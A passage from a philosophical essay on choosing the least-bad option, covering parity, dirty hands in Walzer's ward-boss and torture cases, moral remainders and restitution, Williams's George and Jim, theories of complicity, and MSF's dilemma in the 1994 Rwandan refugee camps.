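These calculations all give each option a single score, which the engineer may be unable to do. Suppose A and a fourth utility, D, are both better than B. A is cleaner than D but more dangerous to work for, and even after careful thought she can't rank A and D against each other.

In his 1997 article *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Amartya Sen distinguished optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal, or best, if it is at least as good as every other option. It is maximal if no other option is better. When someone can rank all the options, the optimal and maximal options are the same. When she can't, an option may be maximal without being optimal. Sen's illustration is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which was better. The ass may have had no best option, but eating from either haystack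 was maximal and starving was not, so it should have eaten from one of them.

Premise 2 of the least-bad argument says that A matches the engineer's values better than any other option does. When D is available, this is false of A, and the same claim about D is also false. It would be absurd to conclude that she may choose neither. She can weaken the premise to "no other option matches my values better than A does", which is true. This supports the conclusion that she may choose A, but not that she must, because the same argument would show that she must also choose D.

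Two options that resist ranking need not be exactly equal, as in the choice between a career in law and one in philosophy. Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues instead, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), that they can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal, being on a par.

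Chang's argument begins with Mozart and a terrible sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative, so the two are comparable. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart and Michelangelo are also comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. The weak point is the series of small steps, because similar reasoning seems to show that removing grains one by one never destroys a heap. John Broome and others think that the hard cases are vague, so there is no definite answer about which is better.

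Choosing between options on a par differs from satisficing, though the two can look alike. The engineer who picks A over D hasn't turned down anything better. Richardson (2009), in *Satisficing*, accepts that having to trade off incommensurable values makes optimising impossible, and calls this a correct but fairly banal insight. That insight does not support Slote's stronger claim that one may knowingly choose the worse option.

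Parity does create a risk for people who choose repeatedly. Suppose the engineer leaves A for D, as she may, since neither is better. A year later A offers her the old job back on the same terms, except that it now releases 22 units a year instead of 20. If this is still on a par with D, she may accept. She has then made two permissible moves and ended up with a plainly worse job than the one she started with. To avoid this, she has to remember the options she has already given up as well as compare the two in front of her.

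### Job seekers who look for the best

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz studied how looking for the best option affects people. They followed 548 graduating students from 11 universities through a year of job hunting. At the start, they used a questionnaire to measure how strongly each student tended to maximise, for instance by looking for better options even when reasonably content. High scorers found jobs with an average starting salary of $44,515, about 20% more than the $37,085 earned by low scorers. But they were less satisfied with their jobs and reported more negative feelings, such as stress and worry, during the search.

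Nobody assigned the students to one way of searching, so the study can't show that looking for the best caused either the higher pay or the lower satisfaction. Anxious, ambitious people may both search harder and enjoy the results less. Salary is also a poor measure of how well a job matches someone's values. The study recorded how students felt at the end of the search, not after several years of work.

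Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse reported in 2008 that the questionnaire was a poor measure of maximising. On a new scale they designed to measure the tendency more directly, people who maximised were no less satisfied with their lives than others. High standards may therefore do less damage than the first study suggested.

If a long search does make the engineer miserable, she can count that against searching further. If the worry raises what she loses by seeking each new offer from 2 points to 8, she should stop at 60 instead of 80. That would still give her no reason to turn down an 80 she already had.

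## Dirty hands: doing right and still doing wrong

Premise 5 of the least-bad argument requires that choosing A break no constraint. Some philosophers think that a person may, and occasionally must, choose A even when it breaks one. In their view, that person does what is right on the whole but still commits a real wrong, which they call having dirty hands. The pedestrian who turns the trolley onto the workman is a possible example.

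The term "dirty hands" comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader called Hoederer says his hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) answered that nobody can, and made the question a standard problem in political philosophy. He meant that an act can be exactly right in utilitarian terms, which consider only the good and harm it does, and still leave the person who did it guilty.

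### The ward boss and the hidden bombs

Walzer argues from two cases. In the first, a decent candidate can win an election he ought to win only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss (a local party organiser) over school construction contracts for the next four years. He is very reluctant. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals, and he may wonder whether he is tempted for the sake of the cause or of his own career. Walzer thinks that if the election matters enough, the candidate's supporters should hope that he goes ahead, though they want the person who makes the deal to be someone who knows that it is wrong.

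In the second case, a politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war that he has always opposed. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate, and there he has to decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader. The prisoner knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings around the city within 24 hours. The politician orders the torture even though he believes that torture is always wrong.

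Most people would expect the politician to feel terrible about this, but Walzer thinks he should also believe that he is guilty. Walzer compares him with a soldier in St Augustine's writings who grieves over killing even in a just war. Augustine thought the soldier had done nothing wrong, so nobody could ask more of him than sadness, whereas the politician thinks he has done something wrong.

Walzer illustrates the difference with the custom of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that none of them knows whether he fired a real bullet. If the execution is justified, the custom is kind because it spares innocent men a feeling of guilt they don't deserve. But one of them might believe the victim is innocent and still take part for some overriding political reason. If the chance that he fired a blank comforts him, he can't have held that belief very seriously.

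A utilitarian might reply that guilt is useful even when it is undeserved, because people who expect to feel guilty will not break good rules too readily. Walzer points out that this explanation undermines itself, because someone who comes to believe that he has done nothing wrong, and that his guilt is only a useful feeling, will probably stop feeling it.

This is a good objection to that defence of guilt, but it doesn't show that the politician is guilty. In the second version of the firing squad, Walzer asks readers to assume that the execution is wrong. Someone who thinks torture is not wrong when it prevents a massacre will say that the politician is like the men in the first version, and that we should help him stop blaming himself.

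### What Walzer takes from Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Machiavelli taught that a ruler must learn "how not to be good". Walzer notes that nobody would need this lesson if cruelty became good whenever it worked. On his reading, Machiavelli thinks a ruler's cruelty remains bad even when it succeeds, although people may agree that the result was worth it or forget the crime. But Machiavelli doesn't say what the ruler should think of himself afterwards, or what penalty he should face.

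The sociologist Max Weber's ideal politician uses violence for good ends, knows that he is giving up his soul by doing so, and suffers for it. Walzer wants politicians to have this kind of inner life, but he distrusts a penalty that the offender sets for himself. A leader can feel anguish about sending people to their deaths, express it publicly, and still do it again.

Walzer prefers the view he finds in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, about Russian revolutionaries who kill and then accept execution. He compares them to people who break a law in protest and accept the punishment. Having to set a penalty makes us look closely at how bad the crime was. But while the state punishes protesters, hardly anyone is in a position to punish a head of government who breaks a moral rule on the state's behalf. Walzer says we must make sure such leaders are punished, but he cannot say who would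 do it.

He also rejects the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's suggestion that the outcome decides whether the leader was guilty. If the police find the bombs in time, the leader will be relieved, but the prisoner will still have been tortured. The leader's victims might forgive him, but "history has no powers of absolution".

### From a corrupt deal to supreme emergency

In 1973 Walzer thought it was often right for politicians to get their hands dirty, but his later standard is much stricter. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that Britain's bombing of German cities was gravely immoral but justified until about the end of 1941, because a Nazi victory was a real prospect and would have been a catastrophe. He called this situation a supreme emergency. He condemned the later bombing of German and Japanese cities as simply immoral. In a later essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia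 of Philosophy, he wrote that dirty hands are permissible only when the community's survival is at stake.

Both of his original cases fail this standard, because neither a few bombs in apartment buildings nor a local election threatens a whole community's existence.

Coady, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that Walzer conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life. A foreign occupier may restrict speech and religion without killing everyone, and many communities have found ways to live under occupation. It is far from obvious that preventing such an occupation would justify killing thousands of civilians. Coady also asks why political communities should have a licence that families and individuals lack. Walzer himself was uneasy about this and admitted that he could not explain the difference without giving communal life "a kind of transcendence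 that I don't believe it to have".

The category may be too narrow in another way. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, criticises Walzer for reserving it for cases in which a community has to kill innocent people intentionally. Neu argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to go ahead with an attack that they know will kill innocent people as a side effect. Innocent people die in both cases, although anyone who thinks that intention matters morally will still see a difference.

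Walzer was right that bombing a city requires higher stakes than winning an election. That is a reason to require higher stakes for graver wrongs, but it doesn't follow that a nation must face destruction before anyone may break a minor rule.

### Thresholds and bad information

Threshold deontology is the view that we may not break a moral constraint for ordinary gains, but may do so once enough is at stake. Suppose the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives. It is then wrong to kill one person to save 5 or 900, but permissible to do so to save 1,000. The threshold for breaking a promise could be far lower.

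Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. It is hard to believe that killing someone to save 999 people is forbidden but that adding one more person makes it permissible. A threshold deontologist can answer that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap. This is plausible, but a leader who has to decide still needs a rough idea of where the threshold lies.

A worse problem is that leaders rarely know how much is at stake. In Walzer's case, the prisoner only "probably" knows where the bombs are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he knows, a 40% chance that he would then tell the truth in time, and a 50% chance that the police would reach the bombs before they explode. Torture would have a 10% chance of succeeding (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). If the bombs would kill 100 people, the leader can expect to save 10. With a threshold of 50 lives, he will order the torture if he counts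 the 100 people in danger and refuse if he counts the 10 he can expect to save.

Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, makes this uncertainty part of a wider criticism. Drawing on the philosopher Henry Shue, he objects that "ticking bomb" stories assume that the authorities have the right prisoner and that torture will quickly produce accurate information, although research finds that such information is very unreliable. Politicians have often claimed that their actions were necessary when they were not. Hall thinks the theory of dirty hands makes this worse because it lets a leader who does something terrible see himself as a noble public servant who has sacrificed his innocence for everyone else. He concludes that responsible politicians should strongly resist such advice and that responsible citizens should distrust leaders who follow it.

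Hall grants that violating someone's rights could sometimes be the only way to prevent terrible things. His argument is about how real people use the theory, and on that point it is convincing. An official who says "I had no choice" should have to show what he knew at the time and why he expected the act to work. Hall adds that citizens often can't get the information needed to check such claims. That is a reason to doubt the official's plea, but the person he harmed may have a claim on him even if the plea is true.

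### How an act could be both right and wrong

If the torture was justified, Walzer's politician did something that was both right and wrong, which sounds like a contradiction. The philosopher Kai Nielsen thought the idea was confused and held that people in this position should choose the lesser evil. On his view, the politician will feel guilty because he has broken a rule that he normally keeps, but he is not guilty. This accounts for the politician's feelings, but it accounts less well for what he owes the prisoner. If the prisoner turned out to have known nothing about any bombs, the politician would owe him more than the explanation that he had chosen the lesser evil.

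Absolutists avoid the contradiction by denying that the politician did right. They hold that torture is wrong whatever the consequences, so he should have refused. Critics often treat this view as fanatical, but Coady points out that utilitarians also allow no exceptions to their principle that one must produce the best outcome. Absolutists usually apply their view to only a few acts, such as torture, rape and the intentional killing of innocent people. Absolutism therefore offers little help with the case of the ward boss, unless one thinks that no stakes could justify a corrupt contract.

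Another proposal is that morality is relevant to every decision but can be overridden. On this view, torturing the prisoner was morally wrong, but the politician ought to have done it anyway because of some non-moral necessity. Coady finds this coherent but possibly false. He describes a passage in the diary of Hanna Levy-Haas, a survivor of the Belsen concentration camp, in which a fellow prisoner told her that the need to survive had replaced morality in the camp. She understood the argument but rejected it, because it would have required her to betray her principles to save herself. The proposal also fits the politician poorly, because his reason for acting, to save people in apartment buildings, is clearly a moral one.

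So the conflict may be within morality. Walzer sometimes describes it as a clash between individual rights, which normally prevail, and a "utilitarianism of extremity", which takes over when disaster threatens. He also appeals to the special duties of political leaders, but these are a weak basis for overriding rights, because special duties usually give way to more general ones. For example, a counsellor at the University of California learned that a client planned to kill his former girlfriend, Tatiana Tarasoff, and told the police, who did little. The client murdered her, and a court later held that the counsellor should have warned her or her family, despite his duty of confidentiality. The theory of dirty hands requires the opposite, that a leader's professional duty overrides the prisoner's basic right.

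Michael Stocker gives a better defence. He argues that moral judgement covers more than deciding what to do. When the politician deliberates, the prisoner's claim counts against the torture but is outweighed. It then counts again when we judge what the politician has done. Stocker calls this double-counting and thinks it happens throughout moral life. Counting the claim twice is legitimate because deciding what to do and judging what was done are separate tasks. For example, someone who weighs the rent against urgent medicine and buys the medicine still owes the rent.

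Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, develops this in terms of rights. The pedestrian is justified in turning the trolley because she saves five people, not because of anything about the workman. He has neither given up his right nor forfeited it, so it still exists even though it is outweighed. Eggert concludes that an act can be permissible, all things considered, and still wrong someone.

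Some philosophers, called specificationists, deny that any right is left over. They would say the workman only ever had a right not to be killed without sufficient justification. Eggert replies that rights would then play no part in deciding what we may do, since we would have to decide that before we could know what rights people have. An example in *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?* (Nick, 2025), taken from the literature on justified rights infringements, also supports Eggert. Someone breaks into a house to steal medical supplies that will save a stranger's life. The theft is justified, but most people think somebody should pay the owner. A specificationist can give the owner a separate right to payment, but that comes close to admitting that a justified act can leave a debt.

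Eggert's account removes the contradiction because an act can be permissible and still wrong someone. It also fits threshold deontology. Coady doubts that a threshold view has room for dirty hands, since an act that passes the threshold is simply right. But the prisoner's right may still exist past the threshold, even though it no longer determines what to do.

Walzer went further than this account, since he thought the politician had committed a "moral crime" and was guilty of it. Eggert shows that the politician may have wronged the prisoner, but whether he deserves blame is a separate question.

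### A test for dirty hands

Eggert's account suggests testing any flawed choice by asking whether the chosen act itself wrongs someone or is only worse than one would like. An act wrongs someone if it breaks a promise to them, deceives them, or infringes some other right of theirs. If a justified act wrongs someone, the person who does it has dirty hands. If it wrongs no one, it is an ordinary least-bad choice.

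| Choice | Does the act itself wrong someone? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer ticks utility A in the town's poll because it pollutes less than B | No | Regret that A is not cleaner |
| She breaks a signed contract with B to work for A | Yes, B | An explanation, and perhaps B's costs |
| She signs a false discharge report at A to keep her job and prevent a serious leak | Yes, the people who rely on the report | A correction, an apology and repair of any damage |
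| The housing official signs an order evicting one family to stop the ministry evicting three | Yes, the family he evicts | An apology, and help in finding a home |

The last three choices leave a person with dirty hands only if they are justified. If the engineer could have prevented the leak by telling the regulator, signing the false report was simply wrong.

Most choices based on partial agreement fail the test, because someone who picks the closer of two imperfect options usually breaks no promise and infringes no right. She can reasonably regret that nothing better was available, but she has no reason to feel guilty about the choice. The test covers only what she does herself. If she takes the job at A, her own work may wrong nobody while A wrongs the people downstream. Whether she shares responsibility for that is a question about complicity.

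Many compromises that politicians find painful also fail the test. The philosopher Bernard Williams separated morally "disagreeable" acts from graver ones, which he grouped under violence. The disagreeable acts he lists range from misleading statements and temporary alliances with distasteful people to broken promises and even blackmail. Only some of these acts wrong anyone. In Coady's example, a leader has to give an important ministry to a competent member of another coalition party instead of a better-qualified colleague. The colleague will be disappointed, but he had no right to the job unless the leader had promised it to him.

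Feelings are an unreliable guide to whether an act wrongs someone. A parent can regret taking away a child's privileges without having wronged the child, and the men on Walzer's first firing squad felt guilty about an act that he asks us to assume was justified. The test relies on rights instead, so people who disagree about rights will disagree about its results. If residents have a right to unpolluted water, for example, any utility that pollutes it wrongs them, even one that pollutes less than its rivals.

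Dirty hands also differ from moral dilemmas in the strict sense. In a dilemma, the moral reasons against each option are equally strong, so whatever one does is unjustified. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, which Nick discusses, a mother arriving at Auschwitz must choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will. Choosing is less bad than refusing, but choosing one child is no less bad than choosing the other. In Walzer's cases, by contrast, one option is supposed to be right on the whole. Nick counts both kinds of case as dirty hands. It helps to keep them apart when using the least-bad argument, because that argument supports an option only if it is less bad.

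Politics provides the most dramatic cases, but the test applies equally to an engineer. Walzer accepted that people could get their hands dirty in private life, and *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands* (Zaibert, 2023) traces the problem to sources outside politics.

### Second-best justifications

Unlike Walzer's politician, who did not start the war or plant the bombs, some people create their own bad options and then defend the least bad way of carrying on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises such a case from Cécile Fabre's 2022 book on the ethics of spying. A country planning an unjust war against another suspects that a particular site is a military cyber facility. It has no right to spy on the site in order to attack it, but spying might reveal that the site is civilian, in which case the country would leave it alone.

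Fabre argues that the country may then have a "second best" justification for spying, and perhaps even a duty to spy. She adds that the spying is still morally tainted, because the country should not be preparing the war.

The country's obligation is conditional. If it is going to attack, it ought to find out which buildings are civilian. That doesn't make the spying permissible without qualification, just as the duty to murder gently if one murders at all doesn't make gentle murder permissible. The country could call off the war and have no need to spy. Since that option wrongs nobody, its leaders can't claim dirty hands in Walzer's sense. The engineer would be in the same position if she had agreed to falsify A's reports for money and then decided to keep the figures as close to the truth as A allowed. Smaller lies would be better than larger ones, but she could still refuse to lie.

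### What the person who acted may owe

A "moral remainder" is philosophers' term for whatever a person still owes or rightly feels after a justified choice. Stephen de Wijze proposes calling the feeling "tragic remorse". He argues that "regret" is too weak, because the person has violated something important, and that "remorse" alone suggests the choice was unjustified. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, questions the common assumption that a good politician must suffer over such acts. This doubt has some merit, since the politician's suffering does little for the victim.

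Nick thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to the politician's feelings and too little to the victims. Her main example is the July 1972 bombing of Claudy, a village in Northern Ireland, where three car bombs killed nine people and injured more than thirty. The police suspected a local priest, James Chesney, of involvement. According to a 2010 report by the Police Ombudsman, senior figures in the government, the police and the Catholic Church agreed to have him moved to the Republic of Ireland, and the police never questioned him. The Ombudsman accepted that arresting a priest might have made the violence worse.

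Nick assumes for the sake of argument that this was the officials' motive, and that they had to choose between preventing further deaths and giving the victims justice. Even so, their choice denied the survivors and bereaved families a proper investigation. In 2010 the government said it was "profoundly sorry", but it refused further investigation. The families received compensation only after a long legal battle, in a confidential settlement that admitted no liability. If the officials' choice was justified in 1972, that might explain their silence then, but not why the families had to fight for compensation four decades later.

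For a smaller wrong, such as being late to meet a friend after stopping to help at a road accident, an explanation is probably enough. Nick accepts this but denies that an explanation is enough when the harm is serious. The person who acted does not always have to make restitution. In the case of the stolen medical supplies, it may be fairer to ask the person whose life the supplies saved to make it. Nick concentrates on officials because they took their posts knowing that they would face hard choices. In a 2018 work, de Wijze argues that a democracy's citizens also owe restitution, perhaps through higher taxes.

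Neil Levy raises the main objection to punishing someone for dirty hands. He argues that people deserve blame only if they could have avoided it by acting differently. In a genuine case of dirty hands, every option involves a wrong. The politician who orders torture wrongs the prisoner, but if he refuses, he fails the people he is supposed to protect. If he chooses the best option, he has done wrong but isn't blameworthy, so punishing him would be unjust.

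Running for office is not an offence, so it can hardly make a politician blameworthy for a choice he could not escape once he was there. This holds even though he chose to enter politics and, in Walzer's view, had a right to avoid positions in which he might have to do terrible things. Levy's objection succeeds against punishment as long as the choice was forced and was the best available.

It doesn't succeed against repair, because people can owe repair without deserving blame. Nick borrows an example from the political philosopher David Miller. A man walking carefully along a pavement stumbles and knocks someone over. Everyone nearby has some duty to help, but his duty comes first because he caused the fall. Nick calls this "outcome responsibility". If it applies to someone who caused harm by accident, it should apply at least as strongly to an official who caused harm knowingly.

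Walzer wanted punishment as well as repair. He said the politician had committed a definite crime and should bear a definite penalty, after which his hands would be as clean as human hands can be. De Wijze, in *Punishing ‘Dirty Hands’* (2013), finds that the standard justifications of punishment do not fit someone who does wrong in order to do right. Retribution is supposed to give wrongdoers what they deserve, but Levy has shown that this politician may deserve no blame. Deterrence would discourage the next politician from doing what, on Walzer's own view, he ought to do.

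A penance avoids both difficulties. Walzer mentions that Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, distinguished killing in war from murder but suggested that soldiers who had killed should stay away from communion for three years. Basil thus treated the killing as serious without treating the soldier as a murderer, and the soldier did not have to set the limit of his own penance. The housing official could accept a similar penance, such as giving up part of his salary for a year to pay the evicted family's rent.

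## Integrity and complicity in what others do

Premise 5 of the least-bad argument can fail if the engineer's job at utility A makes her a party to A's wrongs, even if her own work there wrongs nobody. People in such jobs often say that the wrong would happen without them and would probably be worse. Bernard Williams doubted that this answer is always good enough, and he used two cases to explain why in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973).

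### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do, and his wife has to support them, which is straining the family and harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without George, and that if he declines, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably push the research harder, which is partly why he wants George to take it. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

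Jim is on a botanical expedition when he walks into the square of a small South American town, where soldiers have tied up twenty local people. The captain explains that he chose them at random and is about to have them shot to discourage protests against the government. Because Jim is an honoured guest, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

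Utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot, and Williams thinks it makes both answers look obvious. He believes the answer about George is wrong and the one about Jim is probably right, but far from obvious.

In a case like Jim's, doubting the captain's word does not remove the choice, as Williams explains in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. If *p* is the probability that the captain keeps his promise, Jim can expect 20 − 19*p* deaths if he shoots and 20 if he refuses. Judged by deaths alone, shooting is better if there is any chance that the captain is honest. Jim might reasonably want better odds if he thinks killing someone himself is a further evil. If he counts it as equal to 5 more deaths, he should shoot only if *p* is above 5/19, or about 26%.

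### What Williams means by integrity

Williams traces the utilitarian answers to "negative responsibility", the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He argues that consequentialists are committed to this idea because they ultimately value states of affairs, no matter who brings them about. He objects that this leaves out Pedro, since Jim's refusal would give Pedro an opportunity to carry out a plan but wouldn't make him shoot, and he says a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying.

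This criticism concerns the role of a person's own projects in deciding what to do. Many people build their lives around a commitment to a cause, a career or another person. A utilitarian has to count the satisfaction these commitments bring alongside everyone else's, and give them up whenever that would increase the total. Other people's plans affect that total, so a rival's enthusiasm for weapons research can determine what George ought to do with his life. Williams calls this demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". His criticism does not depend on a general distinction between acting and failing to act, which he considers too unclear to settle hard cases, and he does not think Jim could say that the captives were none of his business.

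Williams rejects the utilitarian reply that George's misery in the job also counts. If taking the job is right on utilitarian grounds, feeling guilty about it is irrational on those same grounds, and a consistent utilitarian should give the feeling little or no weight. George regards his revulsion as a sign that the work is wrong, not as an unpleasant sensation to weigh against his salary.

Williams only hints at why the two cases differ. Jim's objection to killing people may be largely an objection to their being killed, in which case it gives him a reason to shoot. The captives are also real people standing in front of him, whereas anyone George's research might harm is far away or in the future. Finally, George's wife has some reason to care about his integrity, but the captives have no reason to care about Jim's.

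The argument makes a better case that George may refuse than that he must. Whether he must depends partly on what he is committed to. Taking the job and slowing the research down might serve a commitment to ridding the world of chemical weapons, but it would betray a commitment to having no part in making them, however slowly he worked. Another drawback of the older man's plan is that George does good only by being worse at the job than his rival, so he would be drawing a salary for work he hoped would fail.

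Acting with integrity also doesn't by itself show that a refusal is right. For Williams, people have integrity when they act from the motives that are most deeply their own and have the strength of character to do so. A fanatic could fit that description as well as George does. So the engineer who turns down A because of its pollution needs to justify her concern for the river, and can't rely on its being deeply hers.

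### The charge of self-indulgence

If Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead may say that he kept his hands clean when he could have saved nineteen lives. Critics call such refusals self-indulgent, meaning that the person cares more about his own virtue than about the people who will suffer.

Williams replies that the charge of self-indulgence is about motives, and that it is often false. A generous man thinks about what someone needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. Williams compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image as a great Tristan. They may do the same thing, but the second man is concerned with himself when he is supposed to care about Isolde.

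Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. Williams imagines someone who abandons a person who depends on him, for the general welfare, and who seems to care very little about the people this will benefit. He may care mainly about seeing himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A person who gets himself killed doing what he thinks is his duty may be foolish, but we would hardly call him self-indulgent, partly because he loses so much himself.

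People who refuse often say that even if others are going to do evil, it won't be "through me". Williams argues that these words express no particular motive, though they sound like a thought about oneself, because anyone determined not to do something has some further reason. That reason might be a fear of contamination, which can be cowardly, but it might equally be a hatred of cruelty.

This is a good reply to the charge of self-indulgence, but it doesn't show that the refusal was right. Jim could refuse out of pure horror at killing, without thinking about his reputation, and nineteen people he could have saved would still die. Williams adds that we want the world to contain people with such horror of killing, and that we can't expect them to set it aside whenever killing would save more lives. That is a reason to think well of Jim if he refuses, but the families of the nineteen could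 accept it and still believe that he made the wrong choice.

### Joining a wrong and contributing to one

George might accept all this but say that he wouldn't be responsible for the weapons, since the laboratory would make them without him. Whether this excuses him depends on what complicity is. The philosopher Christopher Kutz defends a Complicity Principle in his book *Complicity* (2000), which holds that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part made a difference. One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Almost any one of the thousands of airmen who took part could truthfully have said that the city would have burned just the same without him, so accepting this as an excuse would excuse nearly all of them.

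Kutz's principle relies on a person's intention to do their part in what a group is doing. If George works at the laboratory as one of its chemists, he has that intention, and it is irrelevant that a rival would have replaced him. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, calls the principle an attractive starting point for assigning blame for wrongs such as genocide, where no single contributor is guilty of the whole, but argues that it needs to be expanded. The principle seems to leave out people who help without joining in. For example, a shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a man he knows is a burglar is not obviously taking part in the burglary.

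Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin focus on such people. *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution that helps, or could help, to cause a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are "co-principals", which is worse than being complicit, and each of them bears full responsibility for it. People whose behaviour could have no effect on the wrong are not complicit, although they may be open to other criticism. The shopkeeper is complicit on this view because he contributes knowingly, even if he disapproves of burglary.

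Their 2013 book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin), reduces the assessment to a formula. In the passages that the blogger georgia15 has copied out, blame for an act of complicity is a function of the badness of the principal wrong, the helper's responsibility for contributing, the size of the contribution, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives it in symbols:

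blame = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

RF is the responsibility factor. It depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, both that the act would contribute to something and that this thing was wrong. BF is the badness of the wrong. CF is the contribution factor, which is higher when the help is more central to the wrong, causally closer to it, or harder to reverse. SP is shared purpose.

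Whether the formula applies to George depends on what the wrong is. If the wrong is the weapons research itself, he would be doing it, which would make him a co-principal, and the formula would not apply. Suppose instead that the wrong is a later attack in which the laboratory's weapons are used on a town. The figures below are invented, and are based on the assumption that the rival wants the weapons used. Responsibility and contribution are on a scale from 0 to 1, and badness is out of 100.

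| Worker | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George, who needs the money | 0.8 | 100 | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |
| The keen rival | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 |
| A cleaner who could not have known what the laboratory does | 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

George deserves some blame even though he hates the weapons, because the first half of the formula doesn't require a shared purpose. His poverty reduces the blame, and a gun to his head would remove it entirely by making RF 0. Lepora and Goodin use the same reasoning to explain how a helper can be more to blame than the person who does the deed. If one man forces another to shoot a woman by threatening to kill the other man's wife, the shooter does the worse thing, but the man who threatened him deserves more of the blame.

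The rival's existence matters on Lepora and Goodin's account, but not on Kutz's. Help is "essential" if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, so George's help is not essential when a replacement is waiting. It could still be "potentially essential", meaning necessary on at least some paths to the wrong. For example, the rival might fall ill and leave George as the only chemist who can solve a particular problem. That possibility keeps George's contribution above zero, but similar reasoning seems a weak basis for blaming a Dresden airman, whose guilt hardly depends on whether a reserve crew might have been delayed. Kutz's account handles the airman better, while Lepora and Goodin's is better for the shopkeeper, who joins nothing.

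Oddly, the formula multiplies shared purpose by responsibility but not by the badness of the wrong. A helper who wholeheartedly shares the aim of a petty theft therefore gets the same addition as one who shares the aim of a massacre, unless SP already includes the seriousness of the aim. The result also measures only blame. George's 4 is less than his rival's 30, but more than the 0 he would have if he turned the job down. To decide whether to accept, he has to compare that 4, and the harm it stands for, with the good he would do by keeping the rival out. Lepora and Goodin agree that complicity can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do when it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

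### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians have dealt with the same problem for centuries, and their rules are stricter about purpose. They call cooperation formal when the helper shares the wrongdoer's wrongful aim, and material when he doesn't. A traditional example is a servant who holds the ladder while his master climbs into a house to do wrong. The servant cooperates formally if he wants his master to succeed, and materially if he only wants to keep his job.

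Formal cooperation is always forbidden, whatever good might come of it. Material cooperation can be permissible if what the helper does is not wrong in itself and there is a proportionate reason for it. The reason has to be stronger when the wrong is more serious, when the help is closer to the wrongful act, and when the wrongdoer would struggle to act without that help. Helpers also have to consider whether their example will lead other people to think the wrong is acceptable.

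For the engineer, maintaining A's pumps is fairly remote material cooperation with its pollution, and it might be reason enough that A pays a living wage and emits 30 fewer units of pollution than B. If A asked her to open a valve at night for an illegal discharge, she would be so closely involved in the wrong that the same reasons would probably not be enough. Signing a false report is ruled out whatever the reasons, because she would be lying herself.

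The weak point is deciding what someone's aim is. If George's task is to make a nerve gas more lethal, he has to aim at a more lethal gas, even if he says he doesn't want any weapons, only a salary. Theologians call a helper's act implicit formal cooperation when it makes sense only as part of the wrong, whatever the helper says about it. Many would probably put George's work in that category. Jim's case is simpler, because shooting would break the absolute Catholic rule against intentionally killing the innocent. The traditional Catholic answer is therefore that Jim must not shoot, whereas Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that he should.

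### The camps for Rwandan refugees

In 1994 aid agencies had to apply these ideas to hundreds of thousands of people. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) reconstructs how MSF, which works through separate national sections, split over what to do.

Between April and July 1994, militias under the control of the Rwandan army murdered between 800,000 and one million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. When a mainly Tutsi rebel force defeated the army, the officials and soldiers responsible for the genocide fled abroad and took hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians with them. Some civilians left under threat and others because they feared reprisals. On 29 April alone, 170,000 people crossed into Tanzania and settled at a site called Benaco.

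MSF's teams at Benaco were thinking about the previous year, when breaks in the food supply had caused terrible malnutrition among refugees from Burundi. They concentrated on food, water and vaccination, and few of them realised who was running the camp. The agencies had arranged it along the same administrative lines as Rwanda, which left the old leaders in charge. Those leaders drew up the lists of people entitled to food, exaggerated the numbers and took much of the surplus. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, employed local mayors as assistants at $24 a month, although Tutsi survivors had accused some of them of helping to organise the massacres.

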